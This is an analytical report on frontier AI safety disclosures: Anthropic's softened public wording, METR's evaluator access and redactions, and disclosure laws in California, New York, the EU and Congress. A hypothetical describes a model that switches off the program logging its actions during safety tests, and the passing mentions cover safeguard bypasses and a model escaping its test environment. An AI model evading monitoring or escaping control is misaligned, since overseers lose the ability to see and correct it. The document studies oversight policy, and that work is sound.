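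Anthropic's public statement compared the speed of its research with the speed it would have had without AI, while its policy compares the speed of progress with that of an earlier period. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale and now improve by 18, which is a ratio of 1.8 under the policy. If the easy gains have run out and the models would now improve by only 8 points a year without AI, then AI has more than doubled the speed of research, even though the policy's ratio is still below 2. So "not yet by a factor of 2" did not precisely answer whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, although a reader who knew the policy would naturally have thought it did.

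METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". That threshold seems to be the doubling in the policy.

| When | Whose statement | Had progress doubled in speed? |
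|---|---|---|
| August, public report | Anthropic | "Not yet" |
| August, private version | Anthropic | Probably not, but plausibly |
| Early November, share registration filing | Anthropic | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly, by mid-July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Yes |

These judgements cover different dates, and Anthropic had newer models by November, so the later ones do not prove that the August report was wrong. Cotra works at METR but gave a personal opinion, without having taken part in the assessment or seen its unredacted text. Before METR's review appeared, however, Anthropic had warned investors that the threshold might be close. Liability for omissions, as in the Facebook case, gives a company filing a registration statement good reason to mention a possibility as well as its best estimate.

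### Was the August wording a weakening?

A fair defence of Anthropic is that its central estimate was below 2 and that it thought its errors probably overstated the acceleration. If it had to answer yes or no, "not yet" was the better answer, and announcing every threshold it might conceivably have passed would be over-warning.

But Anthropic had 186 pages in which to give more than a yes or no, and it had already written a more accurate sentence for the private version. The two versions belong to the same report, so new evidence cannot explain the difference. Commercial secrecy does not explain it well either. A rival could learn something useful from Anthropic's training data or its benchmark scores for unreleased models. But the public version had already disclosed that AI was speeding up the research and that the effect was less than double, so a rival would learn little from the admission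 that a number just under 2 might be just over it.

The change weakened the disclosure, because the private version supported a higher estimate of the risk. The effect was small for the speed of research but mattered more for the threshold, since nothing in the public text suggested that the warning might already be due. In most of the earlier cases, editors softened a text by adding a hedge, but here the published claim became more reassuring because a hedge in the private version was left out.

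These accounts do not identify who chose the public wording or why. Someone may simply have condensed a long passage to its main estimate. The wording stood for nearly twelve weeks, until METR's review appeared, and would probably have stood indefinitely if no one had read both versions.

### How METR's terms changed

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised stronger outside assessment. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

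春夏冬 (2026) reported on a Japanese news site, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that METR's team had six people. They could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic gave them computers and a place to work. According to the headline, Anthropic had no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis.

The new terms were a real change. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to write under the older terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it.

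The table shows how the terms differed in METR's publications of 2026.

| METR publication | Anthropic's power over the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report on February and March | Could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed | No important redactions beyond those noted in the text |
| Review of the August misalignment section, 20 October | Could veto the whole review or redact any part | No redactions, and no change to the conclusions |
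| Review of the August R&D section, 5 November | Could redact non-public information | All the redactions that mattered to the conclusions, described in the text |
| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, 5 November | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed a great deal from the November assessment but nothing from the October review, even though its powers to redact were widest in October. This is because the October review was a brief commentary on a single document, whereas METR filled the November assessment with data that Anthropic had never published. There is more to redact when an evaluator has closer access to a company's records.

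The veto was nevertheless the more dangerous power, because its use would have been invisible. METR can annotate a redacted text, but if Anthropic vetoed a review, the public would see only the reviews it had been willing to release, just as doctors who read the journals saw mostly successful antidepressant trials. There is no sign that Anthropic ever used its veto on METR, and Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that it existed. They also disclosed making minor changes to wording, clarity and one point of methodology after Anthropic's feedback. By the test used for the earlier cases, these look like corrections, since the reviewers agreed to them and disclosed them.

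The new terms did not make METR fully independent. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could still decline individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator whose staff use a company's computers and offices depends on its cooperation. Having several evaluators would reduce the damage if one grew too close to the company, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

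### What the November assessment left out

For the second November publication, METR collected evidence between 12 August and 29 October on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, including measurements from training, the computing power devoted to each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR called the access unprecedented.

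The redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it could tell readers that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material.

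METR published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. Some entries have only a vague label because a clear description would have revealed the redacted information.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions on social media. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

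The argument has some force here, because the harm METR was studying is faster AI development, and publishing instructions for it would add to the danger. Mowshowitz regrets that the redactions covered Anthropic's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. A competitor that knew which obstacles Anthropic had overcome, and which had turned out not to matter, would know where to spend its money.

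But the same secrets are valuable to Anthropic commercially, so a company worried only about its market share would redact the same pages and could give the same reason. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check whether each redaction was necessary. Unlike Europe's drug regulator, METR could not overrule a redaction and could only describe the result. The law also sets some limits on what developers may redact, as the next section explains.

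### What the redactions cost a reader

Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Most of the METR team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that a tester can specify and grade clearly. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

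A sceptic who has only the index can defend the claim that Anthropic's progress has hardly accelerated. METR considered that unlikely, partly because of evidence the sceptic cannot see. The sceptic therefore has to decide whether to trust METR without being able to check its reasoning for mistakes.

According to METR's summary, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Additional readers are most useful for ambiguous evidence like this, and they might have judged the risk to be higher or lower than METR did.

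Cotra (2026) had made the general argument six weeks earlier, also in a personal capacity, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra wrote that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI was still at an early stage. Companies do not make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could check, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can give a one-line opinion because accountants have agreed on how to count money, but no such agreement exists for AI risk. Cotra argued that people cannot develop safety standards while they have to rely on "opaque judgment", so the evidence has to be public for others to work out what the standards should be.

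The November redactions are still better described as protection of secrets than as weakening. They are an example of the last of the seven kinds of change in the opening section, publishing a conclusion without its evidence. This weakens a text when the missing evidence would have alarmed readers more than the conclusion does. METR was free to state its conclusions about risk in full, and they were more worrying than those in Anthropic's own August report. The redactions limited how far anyone could verify them.

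The assessment also disclosed a good deal that Anthropic had never made public. It placed unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, dating each by when most employees gained access to it. Mowshowitz argues that anyone looking only at public models could explain the recent trend as a single jump, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. The redacted assessment raised the estimate of risk for readers who could previously judge Anthropic's progress only by its product launches.

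Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full text. Congressional committees obtained Merck's files on Vioxx in much the same way. Members could read the evidence in confidence, without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. The public would then rely on legislators' judgment as well as METR's, and few legislators could interpret the training data without help from Anthropic or METR, which had already seen it.

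## Rules on AI safety disclosures and what they protect

Anthropic voluntarily let METR read its private text, on agreed terms. California, New York and the European Union now have laws on what developers must publish about severe risks and what they may leave out. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. As of December 2026, only the California and EU rules are both binding and in force.

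| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Congress: FRONTIER Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Bill in a House committee | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 |
| What must a developer publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A framework, model reports and audit reports | No duty reported |
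| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Commercial secrets, effectiveness of safeguards | California's, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | No rule reported |
| Who holds the full version? | The developer, for five years | The same | The EU's AI Office | The Commerce Department, and the developer for five years | No rule reported |
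| Maximum penalty for a misleading text | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day | None |
| Protection for staff who object | Yes, for those who work on safety risks | None in the Act | Yes, under EU whistleblower law | None in the bill | No rule reported |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. By the time the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk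 assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. This summary can be part of a system card.

A model counts as released once outsiders can use it, even if the company calls the release a preview. If Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro today and again took three weeks to publish a model card, it would probably break the law, provided the model exceeded the computing threshold.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer that removed a finding about bad medical advice from its card would not break this part of the law.

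Developers may redact text where "necessary" on the grounds in the table. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing the secret. They must also keep the redacted text for five years, but they do not have to give it to anyone, so the state's attorney general would have to suspect something and ask to see it.

The law forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's August claim that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research would be hard to punish under this standard, because its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x. Only the attorney general can sue, whereas anyone who buys shares can sue over a misleading prospectus. The maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and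 the penalty clause does not cover smaller developers.

The protection for staff is stronger. If an employee's job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, a developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a serious danger. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must meet the same standard of proof that the EPA failed to meet in the cases of three of its chemical assessors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with their directors every quarter. The section does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

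### What the state laws lost before enactment

Lawmakers in both states removed safeguards from these laws before they took their final form.

| Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|
| California: annual outside audits from 2030 | No audits |
| California: fines of up to $10 million | Fines of up to $1 million |
| California: whistleblower protection for contractors | Protection for employees only |
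| California: public risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Confidential summaries for a state office |
| New York: outside audits | No audits |
| New York: attorney general can read the unredacted safety protocol | No such right |
| New York: developer keeps records and dates of every revision to the protocol | Developer keeps only what it redacts |

Analyses by the California Legislature and the California State Assembly show the changes in California. The Assembly's committee chose 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The New York State Legislature's first version contained the access right and the revision records. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the loss of the audits. According to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the changes followed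 pressure from the technology industry. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that aligning the two laws makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. Congress gave a similar reason for requiring a single cigarette label in 1965. But a company could have kept one dated archive for both states at little cost, and the requirement to keep revision records was the only provision in either law that would have helped an investigator compare drafts.

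The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York could still restore some of what was lost.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it but is still subject to the Act.

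A developer that signed the Code must send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the European market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. In some cases the developer may send an interim report and complete it within 15 business days. The report contains the results of the risk evaluations and the reasons for going ahead. The developer may redact it only where national security law requires. Later updates need a changelog explaining how and why the report changed.

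The public gets much less than regulators do. Signatories promise to publish a summary only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and anything whose publication would undermine their safeguards. A regulator can compare the private report with the public summary, but the Act's confidentiality rules limit what it can disclose.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It can fine a developer for giving an incomplete or misleading reply to a request for information. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

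EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since the same date. In limited circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example when an authority has failed to act on their report. It is less clear how far the law protects an employee in San Francisco.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one member had pressed for a committee vote that month. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

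The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close the main gap in the state laws. A developer that redacts a published report would have to send the unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they have followed their own frameworks. The auditor could read all the unredacted material, and its fee could not depend on the result.

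The biggest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the text before the government read it. METR's reviews have no such rule. The developer would then publish a redacted copy. If a participating attorney general considered a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the original. The bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main risk to a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

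None of the nine sections of the bill described in Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) protects staff who object. A broader draft in June included whistleblower provisions, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The summary does not list whistleblower protection among these subjects, so California's whistleblower protections might survive.

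Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objected that if the Under Secretary did not want to enforce the law, nobody else could, because the states would have permanently lost their powers. He wrote this before reading the whole bill, which does let state attorneys general opt in and sue for penalties. But they would opt in under rules that the Under Secretary writes, so the worry remains. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the office would have no way to cover it.

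### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX now representing xAI. They agreed that by 31 December each company would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

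Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company would face no penalty for missing the date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. Four weeks is a short time to hire a competent auditor, given that California's legislators had expected the industry to need until 2030. These reports do not say whether the auditors will publish anything or see drafts of system cards.

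### A paragraph cut two days before launch

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue is about to release a model that exceeds every computing threshold. It has signed both the Code and the accord. In a safety test, the model switched off the program recording its actions in 12 of 200 runs, and the draft system card includes a paragraph about this. Two days before launch, an executive who considers the test unrealistic deletes the paragraph. The published card still describes the risk of losing control of the model as low. The executive may be right, but the tester disagrees, and nobody records why the paragraph was deleted.

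California requires developers to summarize the results of their risk assessments. If the test was part of an assessment under the framework, leaving it out may break the law, although the law does not define how complete a summary must be. The developer could also argue that it edited a draft and redacted nothing, since a redaction removes text from the published document. On that reading, it would not have to notify readers or keep the paragraph for five years, as it would if it had blacked out the text.

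The remaining claim of low risk could be a misleading statement, but the executive would claim to have acted in good faith. The attorney general would probably learn of the cut only from the tester, whom the law protects. The public might still not hear of it, because the tester's report is exempt from the state's public records law. The developer would not have to report the 12 runs as a safety incident, because the definition excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

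In New York, a launch in December would have no legal consequences. From January, the outcome would be the same as in California, except that the tester would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

Europe's rules would work better for the regulator. The developer's report to the AI Office must include its evaluation results, so the 12 runs should appear there even if the public card omits them. If the executive removed them from both documents, the developer would break its commitments under the Code, and a misleading answer to a later request could lead to a fine. The public would depend on the AI Office to act.

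If the FRONTIER Act were law, the Under Secretary would receive the deleted paragraph only if the deletion counted as a redaction. But the bill would forbid a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" about its test results, which fits this case more closely than California's wording. The verifier could read the test records and would have to certify that its own report omitted nothing material. It might report the deletion as late as six months after the launch, and readers would then see whatever the developer had not redacted. The bill would not protect the tester. If the model had escaped its test environment, the developer might have to report the escape within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the bill's definition of an incident this way because loss of control counts even if nobody is harmed.

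Under the accord, an auditor might come across the paragraph, but no reported commitment would oblige the auditor to tell anyone outside the company.

### The case for redaction and flexible formats

Some redactions protect the public. A card that explained how a tester defeated a safeguard would teach others to do it, and a detailed result on biological weapons could show which steps a model helps with. From a reader's point of view, trade secrets are a weaker reason to redact, although Anthropic argued in November that publishing its own could also speed up other developers.

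These reasons justify hiding the method more often than the result. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around all of the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public could learn this without learning the technique. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testing confirmed the fix, but the institute could not verify the final version. Transformer complained that a private company was "grading its own homework". Security does not justify withholding the full text from a regulator that can keep it secret. However, a government archive of every developer's weaknesses would attract spies, which is a good reason to restrict access within the regulator, as the FRONTIER Act does for incident reports.

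The argument for flexible formats is that tests become obsolete within months, so a form fixed by law would make developers report results that no longer mean much. SB 53 allows this flexibility by accepting a system card and letting each developer write its own framework. However, this makes it hard for readers to compare companies or notice that a result in the last card is missing from the new one. California's legislators had found that voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient". The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and would require summaries of test results to be machine-readable. This would make missing results easier to spot, although a standard form can also encourage the generic lists found in share prospectuses.

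Companies do not oppose every outside check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at the Capitol that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense". On mandatory testing before release, he said the "right version matters a lot".

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, neither California's attorney general nor the AI Office appears to have announced a penalty over a safety document. The AI Office gained the power to issue fines only four months earlier.

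The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. Fortune reported that OpenAI had rated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk and, according to the group, had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

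The dispute shows that when companies are held to rules they write themselves, a vague framework makes violations harder to catch. The state may have received other complaints that aren't public, since reports from employees are confidential. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of these reports, without names.
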